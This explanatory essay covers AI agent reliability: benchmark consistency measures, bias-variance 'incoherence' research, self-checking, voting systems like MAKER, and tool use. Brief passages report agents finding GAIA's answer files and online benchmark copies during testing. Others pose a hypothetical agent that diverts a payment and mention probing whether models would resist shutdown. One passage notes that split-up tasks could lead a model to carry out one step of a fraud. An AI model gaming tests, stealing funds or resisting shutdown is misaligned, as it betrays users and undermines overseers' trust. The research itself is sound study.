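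Cotra doubts that many long tasks are indivisible. A one-hour bug fix is hard to split between people, but a project of several months can usually be split into pieces that take days or weeks. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, partly because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. Each piece also adds another chance for the whole project to fail, unless something catches the pieces that fail.

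Invoice processing is a simple example of this problem. If a clerk needs five minutes per invoice, a month's 300 invoices take 25 hours, but in METR's terms they are a five-minute task done 300 times. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon did as well on invoices as on software. With a constant hazard rate, it would get 99.6% of them right and have a perfect month about one time in three. With k = 0.6, it would get 97.1% right and have a perfect month about once in 7,000. A manager could not tell from the horizon which to expect, but checking one month's invoices would probably settle it, since the agent would average about one wrong invoice with a constant hazard rate and about nine with k = 0.6.

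## How far repeated runs of the same task agree

Checking one month's invoices shows how many the agent got wrong, but not whether it would get the same ones wrong if it did the month again. If it would, as with the agent that failed only on credit notes, the manager can give those invoices to a clerk. Otherwise, somebody has to check all 300. METR's repeated runs suggested that real agents fall between these extremes, since GPT-5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for about a third of the tasks near its limit.

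### The chance of succeeding every time

The usual measure of agreement between runs is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at one task, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, it was new in the original release of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk that dates from 2024. If p₁ to p_T are the agent's success rates on T tasks, then

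pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_T^k) / T

An agent that averages 90% success can have a pass^8, the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed, anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is lowest, at 0.9^8 or 43%, when the agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task. It is highest when the agent always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, and in that case pass^k stays at 90% however large k gets. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and solves the other half 80% of the time also averages 90%, and its pass^8 is 58%.

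A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The agent that fails at random has a pass@8 of almost 100%, while the one with fixed failures stays at 90%. Random failures are therefore better than fixed ones if somebody can pick out the good attempt, but worse if every attempt moves money.

Published pass^k figures are hard to interpret without the single-run success rate. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports on 18 models that the company tested on office tasks in 2026. The best, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, had a pass^5 of 52%, which is compatible with any single-run success rate from 52% to about 88%. The rate would be 52% if the model always passed the same 52% of tasks and always failed the rest, and about 88% if every task had the same one-in-eight chance of failure on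 each run.

### Twelve measures on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked at more than whether runs end the same way. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, covered 14 models released over 18 months, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*. The final version covers 15 models released over 24 months. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but no GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

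The agents worked on GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and on τ-bench, where they changed bookings and issued refunds for an airline's customers. Only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks were usable, because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words. Runs still differed because of tiny rounding differences in the computation, which depend on things like how busy the provider's servers are.

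| Dimension | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes; the mix of actions; the order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Success with faulty tools; with changed data formats; with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How many tasks involve a broken rule; how serious the violations are |

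Outcome consistency is the measure closest to pass^k. A task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The February version used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, until four readers independently pointed out the mistake. The corrected score is always at least 0.04 with five runs, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2.

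An agent that fails every time is also consistent, so an outcome consistency score means little without the success rate. In the table on Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* page, an agent that answered 79.2% of the questions correctly and one that answered 12.9% both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, the highest in the table.

The number of tasks with each result can be worked out from the τ-bench scores. The paper describes five runs per task, but the scores on Princeton's pages for *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench* fit three runs. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes in 78 attempts (26 tasks run three times each). Each row below splits the 26 tasks by result. Some entries are ranges because more than one split would give the published scores.

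| Model | Accuracy | Always solved | Mixed | Always failed | Failures on tasks it solved in another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 | 8–14 of 62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 | 7–10 of 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 | 7–10 of 16 |

GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the tasks in all three runs, a pass^3 of about 70%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, the figure would have been about 50%. Excluding the tasks it is weak on would therefore help, but less than it would have helped with the older models. At least three-quarters of Claude 3 Haiku's failures were on tasks it never solved. About half of GPT-5.5's failures were on tasks it had solved in another run, and these would remain even if the two or three tasks it never solved were excluded. The numbers are small, so one task more or less would change the proportions noticeably.

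### Accuracy rose faster than consistency

The study's main finding is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The clearest example is GAIA, where accuracy rose from 33.2% for GPT-5.2 to 62.8% for GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. At 0.60, two runs of GPT-5.5 on the same question end differently 25% to 30% of the time. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, perhaps because its agents choose from a short list of tools and have fewer ways to go wrong.

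How far reliability appears to lag behind accuracy depends on the scale used. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Even the weakest agent scores 0.69 out of 1, partly because failing every time counts as consistent. The top-ranked agent scores 0.87, which is only 0.18 higher, while accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%. The two gains are much closer as shares of the gap between the weakest agent's score and a perfect one, at 58% for reliability and 70% for accuracy. The GAIA comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence of a lag, because both models' accuracies are about equally far from 50% and so leave similar room for mixed results.

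Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The Princeton group suggests that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order. The order hardly matters for a research question, but it could be an error to change it in a procedure where approval has to come before payment. A harmless change, such as checking the goods receipt before the purchase order, would lower the score just as much.

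Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more than tool faults did. Most agents kept nearly all of their accuracy with a 20% chance of artificial faults, such as failed calls and login errors. But when GPT-4o rephrased GAIA's questions without changing their meaning, the top-ranked agent on that benchmark, which got 68.5% of the original questions right, lost 23% of its accuracy. An agent may therefore be less accurate in use than it was in testing if a manager rewords its instructions afterward.

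For all models, the most common rule violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of its 78 runs, and the average violation was slightly worse than "medium" on a scale of low, medium and high. A language model made these judgements, so they may contain errors.

Agents could also find GAIA's answers during the test. Each task's folder contained a file with the correct answer, and some agents opened copies of the benchmark online. The researchers blocked both routes for the final version. They used only one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses could produce quite different results.

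Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring consistency as well as accuracy because no current model is near perfect accuracy. They are answering a common objection that developers might as well work on accuracy alone, and they accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. The τ-bench counts give another reason to measure both, because as accuracy rose, a growing share of the remaining failures were ones that a single test run could miss.

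### Whether confidence foretold failure

Random failures would be easier to handle if the agent could identify which runs had gone wrong. After each run, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether these ratings match success rates. For example, runs rated 80 should succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen successful task has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 0.5 on discrimination, according to Princeton's *Methodology* page.

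An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without helping anyone find its errors. If it gets 90% of its invoices right and gives every invoice a 90% confidence rating, its calibration is perfect, but the ratings don't help a clerk decide which invoices to check.

Calibration improved a good deal in newer models, especially Anthropic's, although every model was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved less evenly. On τ-bench, it was 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku (slightly worse than guessing), 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5. For most models, throwing out the runs with the lowest ratings left a set no more accurate than a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, discrimination ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, and the most accurate agent had the lowest discrimination.

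GPT-5.5's 0.72 is the most encouraging of these figures, but it rests on only 16 failed runs. The ratings also came after the work was finished. In the accounts department, even a good warning at that stage would help only if the agent had prepared the payments without sending them.

These ratings are the only confidence signal most customers can get, because the companies that sell the leading models don't usually give access to the models' internal workings. Other methods, such as having a second model read the record of the run, might do better, but the Princeton group did not test them.

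### Splitting error into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, applies the distinction between fixed and random failures to a larger question. Some researchers fear that a very capable AI will steadily pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The alternative is that it will mostly fail by acting inconsistently. The researchers tried to measure which kind of failure is more common, using a standard formula from statistics:

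error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of its answers around their own average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0% (every run makes the same mistake) to 100% (the mistakes cancel out on average). Suppose an agent repeatedly processes an invoice for £100:

| Amounts posted | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
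|---|---|---|---|---|
| £110 every time | £110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| £90 or £110, equally often | £100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| £100 or £120, equally often | £110 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The first two agents have the same total error, but one has a fault that a supervisor could find and correct, while the other is unpredictable.

Suppose an agent passes a pass-or-fail test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Then bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). These add up to a total error of 1 − p, so incoherence is equal to p. The agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has an incoherence of 90%, and the one that always fails the same tenth of tasks has an incoherence of 0%.

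The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about an AI's own attitudes, such as whether it would resist being switched off. For the software repairs, they recorded which of the project's tests each attempt passed. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

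### Longer reasoning and larger models

Incoherence rose with length in every setting. The researchers grouped questions by how much reasoning the models wrote, and software repairs by how many actions the models took. In the longer groups, a larger share of the error came from variance. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run to one open-ended question about disconnection. Such questions have no correct answer to measure bias against, so the researchers could only measure how much the responses varied.

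Harder questions also draw longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split each question's runs at the median length and found that the longer half was clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The same was true of software repairs with more actions.

This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered answers. A model may reason for longer because it started badly or finds two answers equally plausible. Some questions may also have one wrong answer that is quick to reach and several others that take a long argument to reach. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers told the models to reason for longer, and accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So when a model reasons for longer without being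 told to, the extra length seems more likely to be a symptom of trouble than its cause.

Incoherence measures the share of the error that is random, so it need not rise even if harder tasks produce more random mistakes. An agent that was unable to do hard tasks would fail them every time, and its incoherence would drop as the tasks got harder.

The results for model size are mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but about equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the rise on the hardest questions noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance; they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it consistently. The blog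 post accompanying *The Hot Mess of AI* now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent".

The paper also draws on a survey that its co-author Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. Everyone surveyed knew Sohl-Dickstein personally, and they disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein noted that people may find it harder to understand what intelligent creatures are trying to do, and that a less coherent agent could still be more effective if its abilities grew fast enough. The survey is the origin of the idea, but it is very weak evidence about AI.

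### Accidents or wrong goals

The researchers infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. The blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down. On this view, safety researchers should worry relatively more about developers training an AI towards a badly chosen goal and less about an AI acquiring a goal by accident.

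The paper gives two reasons to expect such accidents. The first is that small variations add up over a long run unless something corrects them, which is hard to dispute and fits the experiments with planted errors. The second is that systems which steadily pursue one goal are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, but that doesn't make them hard to build. Systems that can play chess are also a tiny fraction, and developers build them without difficulty by training for it. Developers are also training agents to complete long projects, which requires pursuing a goal with some steadiness.

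A more serious problem is that incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while a model becomes more dependable. The τ-bench counts above give an incoherence of about 11% for Claude 3 Haiku, 19% for GPT-5.2 and 31% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had the highest figure, despite having the fewest tasks with mixed results, because it had far fewer consistent failures. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", which makes this easier to remember, but describing smarter models as "more incoherent" in a headline still suggests that they behave more erratically.

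Variation between runs is also weak evidence of whether behaviour within a run has a purpose. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 99 runs out of 100 and carries out a careful plan to divert a payment in the other. The pass-or-fail formula would rate its failures as 99% incoherent. If the measure were based on which tests failed, an agent that stole by a different route each time would also be rated incoherent. And an agent whose other runs go well can still hold to one mistaken belief for a whole run, as one did when it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. An accident investigator who saw only the pass rates could not distinguish these cases.

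A consistent error also doesn't imply a wrong goal. Most consistent mistakes on science questions probably mean that the model doesn't know the answer. If the goals in the tasks were well specified, as the researchers believe, the experiments had little chance of observing the failure that the paper compares with accidents. The researchers worry that bias from badly specified goals would come to dominate as models improve.

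The narrower finding that survives is that when the models of 2025 failed at longer tasks, their failures varied more from run to run than their failures on shorter ones, so a second attempt was more likely to turn out differently. Averaging the answers of several runs reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs and left bias unchanged, but it can't undo actions already taken, such as sending payments. Whether an AI with a wrong goal would lose track of it over a long task is a separate question. Researchers could test this directly by training models to pursue a known wrong goal and measuring how steadily they pursue it as the tasks get longer.

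## Experiments with self-checking and voting

If a second attempt at a step often gives a different result, an agent can use it to catch mistakes before acting on them. The agent can reread its work and correct what looks wrong, which researchers call self-verification. Or it can attempt the same step several times and use the answer that wins a vote. Both methods require extra calls to the model but no outside source of truth.

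### Models that check their own work

The early results were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, although they got better at fixing code when they could see the results of running it. The difficulty seemed to be finding the error, since *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) showed that models could correct a mistake once told where it was. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction based on a prompted model's own feedback, except in tasks unusually well suited to it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which summarises this research, adds that a second look sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one.

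These studies mostly could not show whether a model was unable to see an error or did not look for it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Fourteen open models without reasoning training corrected far fewer mistakes when the mistakes appeared to be their own. The average gap, which Tsui calls the blind spot, was 64.5%. With a gap of that size, a model that fixes 80% of a user's errors would fix only about 28% of the same errors in its own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models evidently could correct many of these errors.

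Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training examples almost never show anyone correcting a mistake, while examples written by reasoning models contain many corrections. Training a small model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Real errors were much harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and missed, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Cross-Context Review* proposes having the model review its work in a fresh session, where the work no longer looks like its own. If Tsui's figures are typical, this would help with only a small share of the errors that a model misses the first time.

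Reasoning models recheck their answers without prompting but rarely change them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a model reached an answer and kept going. More than 90% of these further passes confirmed the answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

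The 2% figure makes rechecking look worse than it is, since many of the first answers were already right. If a model's first answers are right 70% of the time and rechecking adds 3.5 points, it has repaired about 12% of its wrong answers, net of any right answers it spoiled. In the simple repair formula, that would lengthen the horizon by about 13%. Kang and colleagues also counted only what came after a complete answer, so their figures leave out any mistakes that a model noticed and fixed before then.

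Several developers now train models to check solutions as well as produce them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) explains that even advanced reasoning models that produce good work often struggle to judge whether it is correct without an answer key, so LongCat's training included a phase in which the model grades its own attempts. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training even small models to check their own solutions made them much better at it, whereas training them only to solve problems barely helped and sometimes made their checking worse. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to find and fix flaws in its mathematical proofs before submitting them. A further check tests whether the flaws it reports are real, because a checker that invents problems would spoil good proofs. These results suggest that the failures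 of 2023 were partly due to a gap in training. But the evidence comes mostly from mathematics and similar reasoning problems, where developers can grade millions of attempts, and an agent that handles accounts makes different mistakes.

In a long procedure, each check also adds text and work. Sinha and colleagues told models in the running-sum task to confirm their previous total on every turn and, if necessary, to add up the whole history again. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first, but then the extra text filled their context window, and their accuracy collapsed sooner and more sharply than without the checks. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, because they checked at great length and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Adding up 200 old numbers is itself a long exact procedure, and it is more error-prone than the single addition being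 checked.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. It got all 1,048,575 required moves right. Reasoning models writing out the whole list of moves had failed at around eight disks. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without reasoning training.

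For each move, the system works as follows:

1. It sends the model the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. The model sees nothing else of the history.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. The system discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again.
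4. It collects replies, at least three for each move, until one of them has three more votes than any other. That reply's position becomes the input for the next move.

The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place.

Step 3 is based on the observation that overlong or badly formatted replies are more likely to be wrong. Replies of normal length were wrong about once in a thousand, but replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about once in ten, typically because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. An earlier version of the system tried to repair badly formatted replies, but discarding them worked better because their moves were often wrong too. The format filter also checked some of the content, excluding from the vote any reply whose position did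 not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

Voting settled almost every move in the first few rounds. The number of undecided moves shrank exponentially after the third round, and the longest vote took 18 rounds.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote on a step is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead. If the right answer wins a sequence containing w wrong votes, the sequence also contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, gives a mirrored sequence that the wrong answer wins. The mirrored sequence has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k), which is the original probability multiplied by ((1 − p)/p)^k.

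The factor is the same for every sequence, however long. It is therefore also the ratio of the total chance that the wrong answer wins to the total chance that the right one does. When p is close to 1, this gives

chance that a step goes wrong ≈ ((1 − p)/p)^k

and the chance that all t steps are right is exactly

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−t)

With p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead makes an error 99 times less likely.

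| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The same model without voting would have a 50% horizon of 69 steps. In the actual run, individual votes were wrong closer to one time in a thousand, and at that rate requiring a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error.

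Voting takes surprisingly little computation. A step needs about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, which is barely more than k when p is 0.99. For a 95% chance of success over t steps, k has to be about ln(20t) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up, so k grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

| Steps | Lead needed for 95% success at p = 0.99 | Votes per step | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 2.0 | about 610 |
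| 1,000 | 3 | 3.1 | about 3,100 |
| 1 million | 4 | 4.1 | about 4.1 million |
| 1 billion | 6 | 6.1 | about 6.1 billion |

A procedure a million times longer than the one in the second row needs only twice as many votes per step. The votes on one step can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The cost depends much more on p than on length. A model that is right only 60% of the time would need a lead of 42 for a million steps, or about 210 votes per step. Cost also rises steeply if each call has to make several moves, because two long replies rarely match exactly and most votes are wasted. Meyerson and colleagues therefore argue for dividing work as finely as possible. By their formula, for a given lead and p = 0.99, the whole job costs 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

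### What the puzzle made easy

The Towers of Hanoi task was already divided into steps, and the prompt gave a rule for each, so MAKER tested only execution. Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes it as flawless execution of a known plan and leaves planning as the next stage. In a small follow-up experiment, the models themselves split multiplication problems into simpler parts, voting on both how to split them and the answers. They scored 100% on pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% on pairs of six-digit numbers. These results are encouraging, but most office projects have no well-known method for splitting them up, as multiplication does.

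Each move also had exactly one right answer, which the model could write in only one way, so the system could count votes by looking for identical replies. An invoice total has the same property, but a note explaining a discrepancy does not, because five good notes would have five different wordings and none would get ahead in the vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge which replies mean the same thing. That model's mistakes would add a source of error that the voting formula leaves out.

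Choosing the next move in the puzzle also requires unusually little information, only the positions of the 20 disks and the last move. A search for duplicate invoices requires far more, and Mittal's agents did worse with a shortened history. The designer of such a system would have to decide in advance which facts each call needs, and any fact left out would be missing for every voter.

It is hard to say how much of MAKER's success came from voting and how much from dividing the task into single moves. Isolating steps helped in *LEAD* without a vote, so the division helps by itself. But without a vote, isolated calls with an error rate of one in a thousand would have a 50% horizon of only 693 moves. Isolation also prevents later calls from detecting earlier mistakes, because nothing in a wrong but possible position shows that it is wrong. The vote in MAKER therefore has to catch each error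 at the step where it happens.

Meyerson and colleagues present this design as safer than relying on one very capable model, because each call is given only a fragment of the work, small models can do most of it, and people can audit every step. But a model that would refuse to help with a fraud might carry out one harmless-looking step of it, because nothing in its prompt reveals the purpose. MAKER also weakens the idea that a one-in-a-hundred error rate protects people from long harmful projects, but only for work that somebody can divide into small steps, each with an answer that a majority of votes would get right.

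### Errors that most votes share

The voting formula's most doubtful assumption is that p, the chance of a right answer, is the same at every step. A model's replies to the same prompt are close to independent draws, but p can differ greatly from one prompt to the next, and voting helps only where the right answer is the most likely one.

Suppose a supplier writes "1.860" on an invoice, using the dot to separate thousands, and the agent reads it as £1.86 in 60% of its attempts. A single attempt gets the amount right 40% of the time. A vote that requires a lead of three gets it right 23% of the time, and one that requires a lead of ten, less than 2%. Voting amplifies the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. It would also make the wrong answer look more trustworthy, since nearly every vote in the record would end in a clear win.

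MAKER came close to this problem. If errors had been spread evenly over the million moves, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. The actual number was much higher before the system discarded long and malformed replies. Discarding them lowered it, and Meyerson and colleagues think this helped the result more than the small gain in average accuracy did. A preliminary test had found no shared errors in two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, but a sample of that size can easily miss a handful of bad steps in a million.

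The move that took 18 rounds, number 10,241, is an example of a shared error. The model sometimes read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14, at the bottom, for the top one and concluded that disk 13 could go on top of it. Two of the three leading answers contained this illegal move. They differed only in whether disk 13 was at the start or the end of the list in the new position, so the system counted their votes separately. If it had compared only the moves, it would have combined those votes against the right answer. The right answer might still have won, since it kept pulling ahead when the researchers drew more votes afterwards.

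*Odds Law* (2026) states the limit in general form. If something the voters share sometimes makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right, the error rate of a very large vote approaches how often that happens, and adding voters cannot lower it further. If the shared influence never goes that far, a large enough vote still gets the right answer, but it may need far more voters than if their votes were independent. When the correlation between votes is 0.1, the result of a thousand votes is about as variable as that of ten independent ones.

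Repeated runs of a strong model can be almost identical, in which case voting across them changes little. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of individual people, five times per person. Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of the people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not measurably change the error for the group that the models represented worst.

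Asking different models instead of asking the same one repeatedly has limited benefit, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This was partly because the vote counted weak and strong models equally. Replacing the weak models with stronger ones has a drawback, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate.

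*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this to derive a limit on voting accuracy that a buyer can measure in advance. No vote can be right when every model is wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the rate at which all the models fail together. Across 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, that rate was 5.2% on a set of competition maths problems. Checking the models in pairs does not reveal this rate, because three models can each be wrong on half of the questions, with independent errors in every pair, and all fail together on either a quarter of the questions or none. In Chen's data, estimates from pairs predicted a joint failure rate of just over 2%.

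The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems out of 330, and some of those may not be real failures. A wrong answer key, or a grading program that rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form, would also make all 67 models seem to fail the same problem. The practical difficulty of choosing which model to trust is clearer in another of Chen's tests, where 15 models answered a mix of easier questions. On 96.7% of the questions, at least one model was right, while the best single model was right on 92.3%. Four programs that tried to predict which model to trust on each question closed almost none of that gap.

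### Why voting did little for the running sum

Sinha and colleagues found that voting improved accuracy only slightly on the running-sum task, even though it should suit that task, which also has one right answer at every turn. They had Gemma3-12B answer without written reasoning. On each turn they drew enough answers to use as much text as the model's written reasoning would have taken, and kept the most common one. A larger model did better without voting, and letting Gemma3-12B reason before answering helped far more than voting did.

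Both experiments voted at every step, so the difference in their results most likely comes from what the voters were given. In the running sum, all the voters on a turn received the same conversation, including any mistakes that earlier votes had let through. If the last total was wrong, every voter started from it, and self-conditioning pushed them all towards further errors. MAKER's voters received only the last move and the position it had produced.

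The way the models answered probably mattered too. GPT-4.1 mini worked through each move in a few hundred tokens before answering, so separate attempts could go wrong in many places and seldom went wrong in the same one. A model that has to give a total immediately writes only a few digits, and if it gets the sum wrong, it is likely to make the same mistake again. Sinha and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. Repeating their vote while showing the model only the latest total, with and without written reasoning, would show how much each contributes.

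## Experiments with tools and external checkers

When a model rechecks its own work or takes a vote over several attempts, a mistake that most attempts share gets through. An ordinary program does not share the model's mistakes, and an agent can use one in two ways. It can write code that carries out the procedure, so it has to get one program right instead of every step. Or it can do the steps itself and submit the result to an external checker, such as a test suite or proof checker, which accepts or rejects it.

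### Code in place of steps

MAKER used more than three million votes to make a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi, which a few lines of Python can print in seconds. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that the Apple team had barred its models from writing and running code, which is how a programmer would solve the puzzle. They then tested two OpenAI models on River Crossing. Without tools, o4-mini failed at every nontrivial size and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, o4-mini and the older GPT-4o both solved puzzles with up to five pairs, usually by writing a program that searched the possible crossings.

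Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, measured the difference on the Apple puzzles with four models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, running each setting five times. These are the Hanoi results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out every move | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Write out the moves in stages, with notes | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
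| Write code and work through it without a computer | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Write code and let Python run it | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The other three models also solved every Hanoi puzzle when Python ran their code, but none solved a puzzle with more than seven disks any other way. The gain came from the interpreter, since writing code did not help when a model had to execute the code itself.

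With an interpreter, the length of a task has almost no effect on success. Another of the puzzles, Blocks World, involves restacking coloured blocks. Without code, DeepSeek-V3 solved it in four runs out of five with three blocks and in none with seven or more. With code, it succeeded in one run out of five at every size from three blocks to thirteen. One would expect this if a program is either right or wrong and a right one works at any size. Code therefore made the model worse on the smallest puzzle. A model that writes a program takes one large risk of error at the start instead of a small risk at every step, and on a short task the small risks may add up to less.

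A program will also execute a wrong plan exactly as written. Khan and colleagues gave their two models River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four, which is too large to search exhaustively. GPT-4o guessed at a pattern, used Python to generate the full list of crossings, and returned an invalid answer. o4-mini also started with a wrong method, but it tested the method in a simulation it had written, found that it failed, and switched to one that worked. The comparison seems to rest on one conversation with each model, so it is more an illustration of the difference than a measurement.

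Some tasks are hard to hand over to a program because the model must first describe them to it. *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) tested reasoning models on simplified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, and found that planning got worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves. The models improved only modestly when given a program that solves formally described planning problems. Such a program does not make counting errors, so the remaining errors probably arose when the models described the puzzle to it. Tools for keeping track of facts have also had mixed results. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), agents playing the detective game Clue could record in a table which cards were still possible. The table reduced wrong deductions overall, but GPT-4o-mini made them at about the same rate with or without it.

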